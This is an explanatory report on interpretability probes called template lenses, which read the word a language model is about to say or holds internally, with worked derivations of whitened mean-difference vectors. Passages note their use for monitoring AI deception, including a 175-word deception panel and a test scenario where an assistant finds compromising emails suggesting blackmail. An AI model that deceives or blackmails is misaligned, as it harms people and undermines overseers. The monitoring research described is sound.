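# Probes for the word a language model is about to say, built from whitened mean differences

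## What does it mean to detect the word a model is about to say?

A template lens is a set of vectors, one for each word or phrase on a list, that researchers use to read the internal state of a language model. To find out whether a model is close to writing "photosynthesis", a researcher multiplies the model's current internal state by the vector for "photosynthesis" and looks at the size of the result. The researcher can also add the vector to the model's state, or remove it, to see whether the output changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in July 2026 in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It addresses a limitation of the usual tools for turning a model's state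 into words, which can identify only words that the model stores as a single unit.

### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that several of the studies below use, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries. The model assigns each entry a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The software that runs the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

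A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen3.6-27B this vector has 5,120 numbers. Some parts of a layer bring in information from earlier positions, and others process the information already at the current position. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next one. A residual stream activation (activation for short, written h) is the value of this vector at one layer and one position.

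The last step uses the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. The model first rescales the final activation (normalisation), then takes its dot product with each row by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's score, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so the logits are enough to rank them.

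In the simplest sense, detecting the word a model is about to say only requires reading its output probabilities. Detection becomes difficult at earlier layers, and for words the model will say later or not at all.

### Probes and lenses

A linear probe is a vector v with as many entries as the activation h. Its dot product with h is large when h points in roughly the same direction as v. A researcher can use this dot product as a score and treat any value above a threshold as a detection, or rank the scores of many probes. Some researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine similarity and removes any advantage of long vectors. Usually the researcher fits v to labelled examples, such as activations from Spanish and non-Spanish text. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activation. This doesn't show that the model uses the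 information, as *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out.

Each row of the unembedding matrix is a probe for one token at the last layer. A lens extends this to earlier layers, so that every layer gives a ranked list of words. Three lenses are relevant to this report.

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an earlier layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which is a fair approximation near the output but a poor one in earlier layers.

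The tuned lens first passes the activation through a linear map with a constant offset. Each layer has its own map, trained to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the output, which is a drawback for some purposes. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from just over a third of the way through the layers, with "Mars" ranked lower if it appeared at all.

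The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the technique to which the main text of their paper is devoted. It rests on cause and effect. Suppose one nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position p very slightly. The final-layer activations at p and at every later position q will shift a little in response, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, records by how much. The J-lens averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand text samples:

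J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,q / ∂h_ℓ,p ], with q ≥ p

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the second line is the logit lens again. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with effects specific to that prompt, and averaging over prompts retains mainly the general tendency. The averaged Jacobian also gives each token its own direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) both give this direction in essentially the same form, v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's row of W_U adjusted for the final normalisation. A token's readout direction at an earlier layer is therefore the row the model uses to score that token at the end, carried back to the earlier layer by the averaged Jacobian.

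*J-Space* compares two of the lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtook it. This example is only an illustration, since it uses a single prompt. In the larger comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, the J-lens recovered unspoken intermediate words more often than either alternative on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on an unstated middle step.

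### Words of several tokens

All three lenses end in the same matrix, which has one row per token. A word made of several tokens has no row, so no token-level lens can rank it. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with "blackmail". When they read the J-lens on a test scenario in which an AI assistant comes across compromising emails, the lists contained "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. On a question whose unstated middle step was photosynthesis, the closest match in the J-lens output was "phot".

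Fragments of this kind are ambiguous. Gong and colleagues observe that "black" begins both "black hole" and "black coffee". They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a sentence describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first infer that the object is a black hole. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth.

The obvious fix, adding or averaging the vectors of the fragments, discards word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" receive the same vector. It also performs poorly when order isn't an issue. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in five different models, split each in two ("air" and "port" for "airport"), and checked which of the 500 whole-word J-lens directions was closest to the average of the two fragments' vectors. The closest direction belonged to the right word in 23 to 67 per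 cent of cases, depending on the model. This is far above chance, but too unreliable for naming concepts.

One could also try to extend the Jacobian by differentiating the probability of the whole word. This would require sampling the word's opening tokens before computing anything about the rest, because the second token has no definite probability until the first is in place.

Which words are affected depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The model card *Template lens*, for an independent reimplementation that the Hugging Face user ec75hash published in August 2026 and that has not been peer reviewed, reports that "blackmail" is a single token in Qwen3.6-27B. In the same model, "photosynthesis" and "Beethoven" take two tokens, and "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping" take four. A larger vocabulary will not solve the problem, because many of the things one would like to detect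 are phrases. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection that includes a template lens of 13,174 words and phrases for the same model, gives "ice cream" and "New Zealand" as examples of what the J-lens cannot name.

### The template lens

The template lens gets around the unembedding matrix by starting from the places where a word would come. For each of roughly 12,700 common words, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model over these passages and averaged the activations at the final position. This average is the "template" of the name. At each layer, the finished vector for a word w is

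t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the word mean, the average activation over the passages for w, and μ is the average over the passages for all words. Their difference shows what distinguishes the moment before w from the moment before any other word on the list. The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary and co-vary across the passages, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. I is the identity matrix, and λ, the ridge term, is a small positive number that keeps the inversion stable.

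The formula doesn't depend on how w is spelled or split into tokens, so a four-token name gets one vector, just as a one-token word does. Reading an activation means taking its dot product with every t_w from the same layer and ranking the words by the results, with no unembedding step.

### The next word, the topic and the held concept

A high score for a word can mean different things. Gurnee and colleagues found two of them at the same position in a text when they used the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", then read the activations at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, but in the last few layers it changed to "edly", the fragment that completes the word.

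The reading "edly" is a detection of the next word. Such readings dominate in the final layers, which the paper calls the "motor" layers. The share of positions where the J-lens agrees with the model's actual next token is close to zero in the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle and jumps in the final few. "Orange" is a held concept, which in this report means a concept that is present in the activation and available to later computation, whether or not the word is about to appear. The standard example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, yet the J-lens ranks it highly at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the spider component of the activation for the ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than the ranking alone because it shows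 that the answer depended on what the probe had picked up. Anthropic adds in its plain-language summary that a model can use a held concept for several purposes, such as retrieving the capital, currency or continent once "France" is active.

Third, the score may reflect only the topic. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark" in a list, the J-lens readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list's 80 words all came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues take the words collectively to represent the shared category, which seems right, so a high score for "whale" may mean only that the text is about sea animals. This matters a good deal for monitoring a model's conduct. *Template lens* uses a panel of 175 words, many of them about deception,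 and reports that nothing in it yet separates a model that is talking about deception from one that is being deceptive. Separating the two would require passages with the same content but different intent.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model can evidently use information without holding it in a form that these methods can read. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a passage written in the past tense, its predictions fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. The word did appear once they asked the model when the events took place.

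The line between next word and held concept is also less sharp than the examples suggest. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the J-lens average. Some of the strong pairs link a position to its own prediction or to one nearby. Others involve a few positions that influence, or collect influence from, much of the text, and the researchers associate these with concepts. When they kept or deleted the first kind of pair to try to separate next-word detection from concept detection, the two tended to improve or worsen together. They describe this work as unfinished. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they located the boundary of the motor layers empirically and have no principled definition of it.

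The distinction matters for the template lens because each template vector is built from passages that stop just before the word appears, while most of the tests use multi-hop prompts, where the target is an intermediate concept that the model does not go on to write. Good results on these prompts therefore depend on the assumption that the direction marking a word just before it appears also marks the concept when it stays unspoken. The J-lens gives some reason to believe this, since it is also derived from effects on output and still picks up "spider". But the J-lens measures what happens when an activation changes, whereas a template vector records which activations accompany a word. Passages that end just before "photosynthesis" will tend to be about plants and light, however much the setting varies, so the vector is likely to include some of the topic along with the word. Gurnee and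 colleagues also noticed that template readouts sometimes favour the next word, skipping to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, at the expense of the intermediate concept.

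## How are the passages written and turned into a vector?

Building a template lens requires no training or gradients. The studied model only has to read many short passages. Most of the work is in writing these passages well, because anything the passages for a word have in common can end up in that word's vector, even if it is unrelated to the word.

### The procedure

The Anthropic team's method comes down to five steps:

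1. Choose the vocabulary (about 12,700 words in the original).
2. Have a language model write the passages for each entry w. The Anthropic team told Claude to vary the topic, the frame (a letter or a news report, say) and the register, which is the level of formality. They also forbade it to use w anywhere in the passage.
3. Run the studied model on each passage and take the activation at the last token, at every layer.
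4. At each layer, compute the word means, the overall mean and the covariance, and combine them into the template vectors.
5. Store the vectors, one for each entry at each layer.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into a few lines of pseudocode, where n_w is the number of passages for w and N is the total for all words.

```
for each word w, for each passage p written for w:
    run the model on p
    for each layer l:
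        h = activation at the last token of p
        sum[l, w] += h
        outer[l]  += h hᵀ

for each layer l:
    mu    = (total of sum[l, w] over all w) / N
    Sigma = outer[l] / N − mu muᵀ
    for each word w:
        mu_w    = sum[l, w] / n_w
        t[l, w] = (Sigma + lambda I)⁻¹ (mu_w − mu)
```

The running totals save a lot of space. For a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, storing every activation from 200 passages for each of 12,700 words would take more than 1.5 terabytes. The program also inverts the matrix only once per layer, so each word then requires just one multiplication.

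### One word worked through

Take "photosynthesis". Suitable passages might read:

> We finished respiration last week, so on Monday Year 9 will look at how green plants make sugar from light, water and air. Please read the chapter on

> The device splits water with sunlight, then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make fuel. Its inventors describe it as artificial

> Ash from the eruption dimmed the sky for months, and the algae at the surface of the lake no longer had enough light for

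The passages have different settings and different last words. The program runs the model on each passage and keeps the activation at the last word, here "on", "artificial" and "for". Averaging over enough passages removes most of what is specific to schools, fuel devices or volcanoes. What the passages share remains, such as the fact that "photosynthesis" is about to come next and, less usefully, that they all mention light.

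Passages meant to lead to the word "photosynthesis" can go wrong in several ways. "Photosynthesis needs light, so without a lamp there can be no" already contains the word, so the model can predict it by copying. "The fern looked pale, so she moved it to the window to give it more" leads to "light" or "sun", so its activation doesn't belong in the average for "photosynthesis". One passage like "Plants make sugar from light by a process called" is harmless, but if fifty follow that pattern, the vector will partly detect definitions.

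Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens as a baseline for their own method. They generated 200 passages per concept and rejected any that contained the target, one of its content words or a variant of its form. For "black hole", this would rule out "hole" as well as the full phrase. They also rejected complete sentences, after which the model would be predicting the start of a new one. Finally, they rejected "naming-style" prompts, which presumably means passages with endings such as "a process called". The model then read each remaining passage with no instructions around it.

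The word just before the gap can also reveal the target. *Template lens*, the independent reimplementation by ec75hash, includes a pilot with 12 words and 64 passages for each. ec75hash fitted the vectors on 52 of the 64 and tested them on the other 12. One test used the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, which depend only on the last token. The template vectors identified the right word 31 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The preceding word was evidently informative; "in", for example, is more likely to come before "Paris" than before "blackmail". Some of this pattern also exists in ordinary text, and the vectors would benefit from it there too. But it means that a correct reading in an early layer does not necessarily show that the model has predicted the target. Testing on held-out passages is a weak safeguard here, because the same writer produced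 them under the same instructions and with the same habits.

### What each word is compared with

The negatives for each word, meaning the examples it is contrasted with, are the passages for all the other words. Every activation in the pool therefore comes from the end of an unfinished passage, just before a listed word. Whatever these positions have in common appears in both μ_w and μ, so it cancels in the subtraction.

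The Anthropic team describe this step as centring on the mean of all *other* words, although μ in their formula covers the whole set of passages, those for w included. The two versions give the same direction. Suppose there are W words with equally many passages, and let μ_rest be the mean over all words except w. Then

μ = (1/W) μ_w + (1 − 1/W) μ_rest

and subtracting both sides from μ_w gives

μ_w − μ = (1 − 1/W) (μ_w − μ_rest).

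The factor is 0.917 for 12 words and 0.99992 for 12,700. It is the same for every word, so it changes neither the directions nor the ranking. If the words have unequal numbers of passages, the factor becomes 1 − n_w/N and μ_rest becomes the mean over all the remaining passages. The factor then scales each word's vector by a slightly different amount, but the directions stay the same.

This makes it easier to add a word later. *Template lens* suggests writing passages for the new word, collecting their activations and reusing the stored covariance. If the stored mean μ is also reused, it leaves out the new word, but the equation shows that this is harmless.

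For ranking, the choice of μ matters less than one might expect. The difference between the scores of two words w and v for the same activation h is

t_w · h − t_v · h = (μ_w − μ_v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ h,

from which μ has disappeared. Changing μ raises or lowers every word's score by the same amount, so a ranking by plain dot products comes out the same. The choice does have an effect when a researcher sets a threshold for a single word, adds the vector to the model's state or scores by cosine similarity, because cosine scoring divides by a length that depends on μ. The public lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* uses cosine similarity, and Gong and colleagues also normalise their vectors before scoring.

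In those cases the choice of vocabulary affects the vectors. The 175-word panel in *Template lens* has 62 words about deception, 12 about deception by AI systems, 25 about honesty, 48 neutral controls and 28 words kept from earlier testing. Because 74 of the 175 words concern deception, μ contains about two-fifths of whatever the deception passages share. Subtracting μ removes that much from the vector for "duplicity" and gives the vectors for neutral words a negative amount of it. Subtracting the mean of a general list of 12,700 words would remove almost none of this shared part.

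Gong and colleagues took their vocabulary from Open English WordNet, a lexical database. They removed adjectival and adverbial expressions, verb phrases and Latin species names, and kept only entries of two to six tokens. They used the 38,400 most frequent of the 87,157 concepts that remained. Nearly all the negatives are therefore nouns or noun phrases, so the signal that a noun is coming cancels in the mean difference, along with everything else the concepts share. Each vector then contains little that distinguishes a position before a noun from one before "of".

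None of these builds includes ordinary running text among its negatives. ec75hash compensates for this at the reading stage. *Template lens* supplies the mean and standard deviation of each panel word's score at 3,936 positions in Wikipedia text, and the reading software reports how many standard deviations a new score lies above that mean. This puts the words on a common scale but doesn't change the vectors' directions.

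### Topic leakage

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how the topic gets into a vector. The first number measures how much the text is about plants and light, and the second measures how strongly the model expects "photosynthesis". The passages above might give (4, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3), with a mean of (3, 3). The passages for the whole vocabulary cover every subject, so μ is close to (0, 0) and the mean difference is about (3, 3).

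A text about ferns in which the next word is "leaf" might have activation (4, 0). If we ignore the covariance, its score for "photosynthesis" is 12. A text on an unrelated subject that is about to mention photosynthesis, with activation (0, 3), scores only 9, so the probe wrongly ranks the fern text higher.

Suppose the researcher instead subtracts the mean of new passages on the same topic that lead to other words, such as "chlorophyll" or "leaf". If this mean is (3, 0), the difference becomes (0, 3). The fern text now scores 0 and the other text still scores 9.

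Varying the topics lowers the first number, as in the passage about the fuel device, but can't bring it to zero in every passage.

Ranking words against each other partly corrects this problem. The vector for "leaf" has the same topic component plus a component for "leaf" itself, so in the fern text "leaf" should rank above "photosynthesis". But "photosynthesis" will still rank above "invoice". Someone reading the whole list can allow for this, but an automatic monitor that tracks a single word can't, so same-topic negatives seem most worth the effort for such monitors.

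The Anthropic team, Gong and colleagues, and ec75hash all describe how they built their negatives, but none mentions same-topic passages. The nearest parallel comes from research on image models. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) derives a direction for each written word by placing the word on 96 background images. Each resulting picture is paired with a control that has the same background but scrambled, illegible lettering. The word's direction is the average difference between the pictures and their controls, minus the average of that difference across the whole vocabulary.

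The paper also reports that its qualitative conclusions were the same without the controls, but this offers only limited reassurance for the template lens. Every word in the image study appears on the same 96 backgrounds, so centring removes most of the backgrounds' influence even without the controls. Passages for "photosynthesis" and "invoice" can't all cover the same subjects, and centring doesn't remove that difference.

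Matched negatives might also remove too much. If the model represents photosynthesis partly through its representations of plants and light, subtracting the topic removes part of the concept. The probe could then become better at detecting the next word and worse at recovering a concept the model never writes. Comparing both kinds of vector on the same multi-hop prompts would show whether this happens.

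### Continuations the model does not expect

Claude's idea of a natural continuation may differ from the studied model's. The direct check is to compute the probability that the studied model itself gives to the target. For a word made of the tokens a, b and c, this is

P(w | passage) = P(a | passage) · P(b | passage, a) · P(c | passage, a, b),

and a single run on the passage with the word appended supplies all three factors. A low value suggests that the activation belongs to the approach of some other word.

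ec75hash carried out a check of this kind for the 175-word panel, using the target's rank at the end of each passage. For 13 words, among them "infiltrate", "scheming" and "duplicity", the model rarely placed the target among its 50 most likely continuations. According to *Template lens*, the vectors for these words respond erratically, and the reading software leaves them out.

Refitting the vectors on only the passages where the model predicted the intended word made accuracy worse, which ec75hash attributes to having too few passages left. Each word had only 56 fitting passages before filtering, and a smaller sample makes the word mean noisier, so the result is weak evidence against the filter. One could write replacements until each word had 56 passages again, but a strict filter would probably favour definitions and stock phrases, which are the most predictable and least varied passages.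 The rules that Gong and colleagues list cover only the wording of the passages and don't include a check against the model's predictions.

Another option is to let the model write the text. *oracle-lens-data*, a dataset for a related method, contains about 1.5 million conversations in which Qwen3.6-27B produced the replies. Its capture program picks short stretches of these replies and records the activation just before each one, so the text that follows each activation is always the model's own. Using this approach for single words would remove the mismatch between the two models. It would also give less control, since rare words seldom come up and the target word may already have appeared earlier in the conversation.

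### Similar words and different spellings

In the last layers, the activation mostly encodes the next token, which is "New" just before either "New Zealand" or "New York". The word means for the two names may then be almost equal, unless the activation also carries enough information about the rest of the name. This problem won't show up if the vocabulary has only one of the two names, because a vector that detects only "New" will look like a good probe for "New Zealand". The 12-word pilot in *Template lens* has this weakness, since no two of its words begin with the same two letters. A test can avoid this weakness by including words that begin alike and reporting how often the lens confuses them.

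Synonyms are hard to separate because the same passages suit both words. On the 175-word panel, the vectors at layer 60 ranked the right word first for 31 per cent of the held-out passages, against 0.6 per cent by chance. They picked the right group of words, such as deception or honesty, 65 per cent of the time, against about 25 per cent by chance. ec75hash therefore calls the panel a coarse instrument and sorts its readings by group. Knowing the group may be enough for monitoring, since it hardly matters there whether the model is close to "deceit" or to "duplicity", but it isn't enough to name a particular concept.

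Words with several meanings cause the opposite problem. Even when all the passages are written for one sense, the vector can evidently respond to another. The panel's word list includes hints about the intended sense, but the vector for "bluff" still responds at the word "cliff", presumably because a bluff is also a steep bank.

The vector depends on the exact form of the target word, which the formula does not show. Most tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "photosynthesis" after a space and "photosynthesis" after an opening quotation mark are different tokens or sequences of tokens, and the capitalised form is different from both. Late activations encode a particular next token, and hence a particular form of the word. A passage should therefore stop at the last letter of its last word. If it ends with a space, it already contains the space that belongs to the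 target, which leaves the model in a position that is rare in ordinary text.

ec75hash and Gong and colleagues both count a word's tokens with one space in front, as it would appear in the middle of a sentence. By excluding complete sentences, Gong and colleagues also keep the target away from the start of a sentence, where it would need a capital letter. This makes the passages consistent. The resulting vectors may be less sensitive to the same word in a heading, and a few passages of that kind among the test items would show by how much.

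### Costs and public builds

According to the Anthropic team, a template lens needs a few hundred forward passes per word, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a passage. At 200 passages per word, their vocabulary would require about 2.5 million passes. The J-lens needs only one set of backward passes per layer, which covers every token in the vocabulary.

Individual runs are quick because the passages are short. ec75hash fitted the 12-word pilot on 624 passages in 134 seconds on a single graphics processor, and the larger panel on 9,800 passages in about 13 minutes. Gong and colleagues needed nearly 7.7 million passages for their 38,400 concepts. For Qwen3.6-27B, they put the computing time at 20 to 30 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the fees for access to a commercial model at $1,500 to $2,000. At ordinary rental prices, the fees far exceed the cost of the processor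 time. The passages can be reused with another model, but the activations have to be collected again.

Anyone who only wants to read Qwen3.6-27B can download finished vectors. The template lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* comes in two versions. The base version has 13,174 rows, one for each common word, named entity or multi-token concept. The other adds 557 phrases, for a total of 13,731 rows. Some of the additions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. In both versions, each row has a vector of 5,120 numbers for each of the 64 layers. The base version takes up 8.6 gigabytes. A text file lists the word or phrase for each row.

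According to the collection, a Python module called global_workspace.template_lens produced the vectors. This module very probably belongs to global-workspace, a GitHub repository from the account camilablank, which also hosts the lens collection on Hugging Face. *oracle-lens-data* includes a direction to download that repository, and *Oracle Lens*, a set of trained models from the same project, cites a module from the same package for its code.

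The download contains the vectors and the word lists, but not the passages, the word means or the covariance. A user can read activations with it, but can't check how a passage was worded or add a word by the same method. *Template lens* covers far fewer words and only every fourth layer, but it includes all the missing data, along with the scripts for fitting and testing.

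## Why multiply by the inverse covariance?

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Many researchers use the plain mean difference as a probe, but any component it has along a highly variable direction can dominate the score while carrying little information about the word. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces that component's weight.

Activations can vary far more in some directions than in others. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined activations in 25 language models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest entries reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and very few directions accounted for 90 per cent or more of Qwen's variance. Without the inverse covariance, a dot product could depend mostly on those few directions, whatever the word.

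### Fisher's linear discriminant

The correction goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1936. Take two groups of activations, one from passages that lead up to the word w and one from all other passages. Assume that both groups have Gaussian distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix S. Apart from a constant that both groups share, the log density of an activation h in group k is

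−½ (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that h belongs to the first group equal the difference between the two log densities plus the log of the prior odds. When one multiplies out the brackets, the term hᵀS⁻¹h occurs in both densities and cancels. What remains is linear in h:

log [ P(w | h) / P(not w | h) ] = δᵀ S⁻¹ h + c, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The constant c contains the prior odds and the two means but not h. The slope, S⁻¹δ, is Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that under these assumptions no other score, linear or nonlinear, separates the groups better. If the covariances differed, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved.

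The assumptions can't hold exactly for a template lens, because the second group is a mixture of thousands of clusters, one for each of the other words. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that activations are not Gaussian. Even without these assumptions, S⁻¹δ is the direction that maximises the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to the standard deviation of the scores within a group. This ratio is called the separation below.

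Whitening explains why. The matrix S^(−1/2) rescales activations so that every direction has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated. Once all directions are equally noisy, the best direction is simply the line from one mean to the other. Applying the rescaling to both the mean difference and the activation gives

(S^(−1/2) δ) · (S^(−1/2) h) = δᵀ S⁻¹ h,

which is Fisher's score again. The rescaling acts twice, once on each vector, so the probe divides each uncorrelated coordinate by its variance and not by its standard deviation.

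### Two small examples

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, with S = diag(100, 1) and δ = (2, 1). The first coordinate, which might reflect the formality of the text, has a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The groups differ by more on the first coordinate, but that difference is only a fifth of a standard deviation, while the difference on the second is a full standard deviation.

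The separation of a probe v is vᵀδ / √(vᵀSv). For the plain mean difference, v = (2, 1), this gives

5 / √(4 · 100 + 1) = 5 / 20.02 ≈ 0.25.

The whitened probe is S⁻¹δ = (0.02, 1), and its separation is

1.04 / √1.04 = √1.04 ≈ 1.02.

The plain difference does worse than the second coordinate alone, because it adds a lot of noise and very little signal.

Researchers usually report such results as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every positive example scores higher than every negative one. For Gaussian scores with equal variance, the AUC is Φ(separation / √2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The plain difference has an AUC of about 0.57 and the whitened probe about 0.76.

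When coordinates are correlated, whitening can give weight to a coordinate on which the groups do not differ. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the groups differ only on the first, so that δ = (1, 0). The whitened probe is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate gets a large negative weight because it shares most of its noise with the first, and subtracting it removes that shared noise. The separation rises from 1 for the plain difference to 2.29 for the whitened probe, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

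*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same situation for probes of whether a statement is true. If an unrelated feature lies at an oblique angle to the truth direction, the best classifier tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. A good probe therefore may not point in the direction of the concept it detects, which matters for steering.

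### The same vector from regression

There is another route to the template vector that requires no assumption about the shape of the groups. Label every passage y = 1 if Claude wrote it for w and y = 0 otherwise. Then fit a linear function b + vᵀh that minimises the mean squared error in predicting the label, plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of v. This is ridge regression, and its solution is

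v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, y).

Here Σ is the covariance of all passages together, as in the template formula. The remaining factor is Cov(h, y) = E[h y] − E[h] E[y]. Since y is zero except on the passages for w, E[h y] equals P(w) μ_w, where P(w) is the share of passages that belong to w. E[y] is also P(w), and E[h] is μ. Therefore

Cov(h, y) = P(w) (μ_w − μ) = P(w) δ_w,

and

v = P(w) (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ_w = P(w) t_w.

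The template vector is thus a linear classifier trained with squared error, which has a closed-form solution. If every word has the same number of passages, P(w) is a common factor and doesn't affect the ranking. A single regression with a separate 0/1 label for each word would give the whole template lens at a layer.

Li and Subramani used essentially this regression, without centring, to try to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the activation at the word itself. In English the probes were 80 to 100 per cent accurate in early layers and less accurate in later ones. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, one for each word form. It did nearly as well, so most of the accuracy came from memorising word forms. Their task concerns a word the model has already read, but the result supports the earlier caution about template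 vectors that detect the last word of a passage instead of predicting the next one.

### Total or within-word covariance

Fisher's discriminant uses S, the covariance inside each group, while the template formula uses Σ, the covariance of all passages around their common mean. Σ is larger because it also includes the gap between the group means. When the task is to tell one word from everything else, this makes no difference to the direction. With p for the share of passages that belong to w, the total covariance is

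Σ = S + p(1 − p) δδᵀ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of such a product, and from it follows

Σ⁻¹δ = S⁻¹δ / (1 + p(1 − p) δᵀS⁻¹δ).

The denominator is a single number, so the two vectors are parallel, and they remain parallel if we add the ridge term to both matrices. With 12,700 words, their lengths are also nearly equal, because the denominator is only about 1.008 even for a word with a separation of 10. Gurnee and colleagues are therefore right to call t_w the linear discriminant direction for w, although they compute Σ over the full set of passages.

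Choosing the right word from a long list is a different task. The "everything else" group in the calculation above contains the passages for thousands of words, so its covariance includes the differences among those words. A model for ranking words would have one cluster per word, and its covariance, the within-word covariance Σ_in, would measure only the spread of passages around their own word's mean. The total covariance is Σ_in plus the covariance of the word means.

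We can always choose coordinates, called discriminant coordinates, in which Σ_in is the identity matrix and the word means vary independently along each axis. Let θ be the ratio of between-word to within-word variance along one of these axes. The total variance there is 1 + θ, so whitening with Σ multiplies that coordinate's contribution to the score by 1/(1 + θ), while whitening with Σ_in leaves it unchanged. Whitening with Σ therefore shrinks the coordinates that best distinguish words the most, because they have the largest θ.

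This scaling can reverse the ranking of two words. Suppose θ is 9 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second, which gives factors of 0.1 and 0.8. Word A's mean difference is (3, 0) and word B's is (0, 1). An activation at (3, 1.5), measured from the overall mean, is much closer to A's mean than to B's.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-word covariance | 3 · 3 = 9 | 1.5 · 1 = 1.5 |
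| Total covariance | 0.1 · 9 = 0.9 | 0.8 · 1.5 = 1.2 |

The total covariance puts B first. How often this happens in a real model depends on how much θ varies across coordinates. The two rankings would agree if θ were equal on all coordinates or small on all of them. Gurnee and colleagues use the total covariance and report no comparison with the within-word version. The comparison would take little extra computation, because Σ_in is Σ minus the weighted average of δ_w δ_wᵀ over all words, and a build already has Σ and the δ_w vectors.

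The total covariance is still the correct choice for a monitor that tracks a single word against a threshold. It may also suit activations that carry several concepts at once, where variation due to the other concepts really is noise. The argument that uses Stein's lemma to connect template vectors to the J-lens also requires the total covariance.

### From vectors to a ranking

Under the Gaussian model with one cluster per word, the log-probability of word w given the activation h is, apart from a term common to all words,

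δ_wᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (h − μ) − ½ δ_wᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ δ_w + log P(w).

Unlike this expression, the template lens's plain dot product t_w · h does not centre the activation and omits the last two terms. The centring and these two terms together form the intercept, and each omission can change the ranking of the words.

Subtracting μ from the activation h lowers the score of w by t_w · μ, which differs from word to word. Changing μ inside t_w, by contrast, shifts all scores equally. For example, suppose the activation has a single coordinate with variance 1 and overall mean 10, and the mean difference is +1 for word A and −1 for word B. An activation of 9 equals the mean for B, yet the uncentred scores are 9 for A and −9 for B. After centring, they are −1 and +1.

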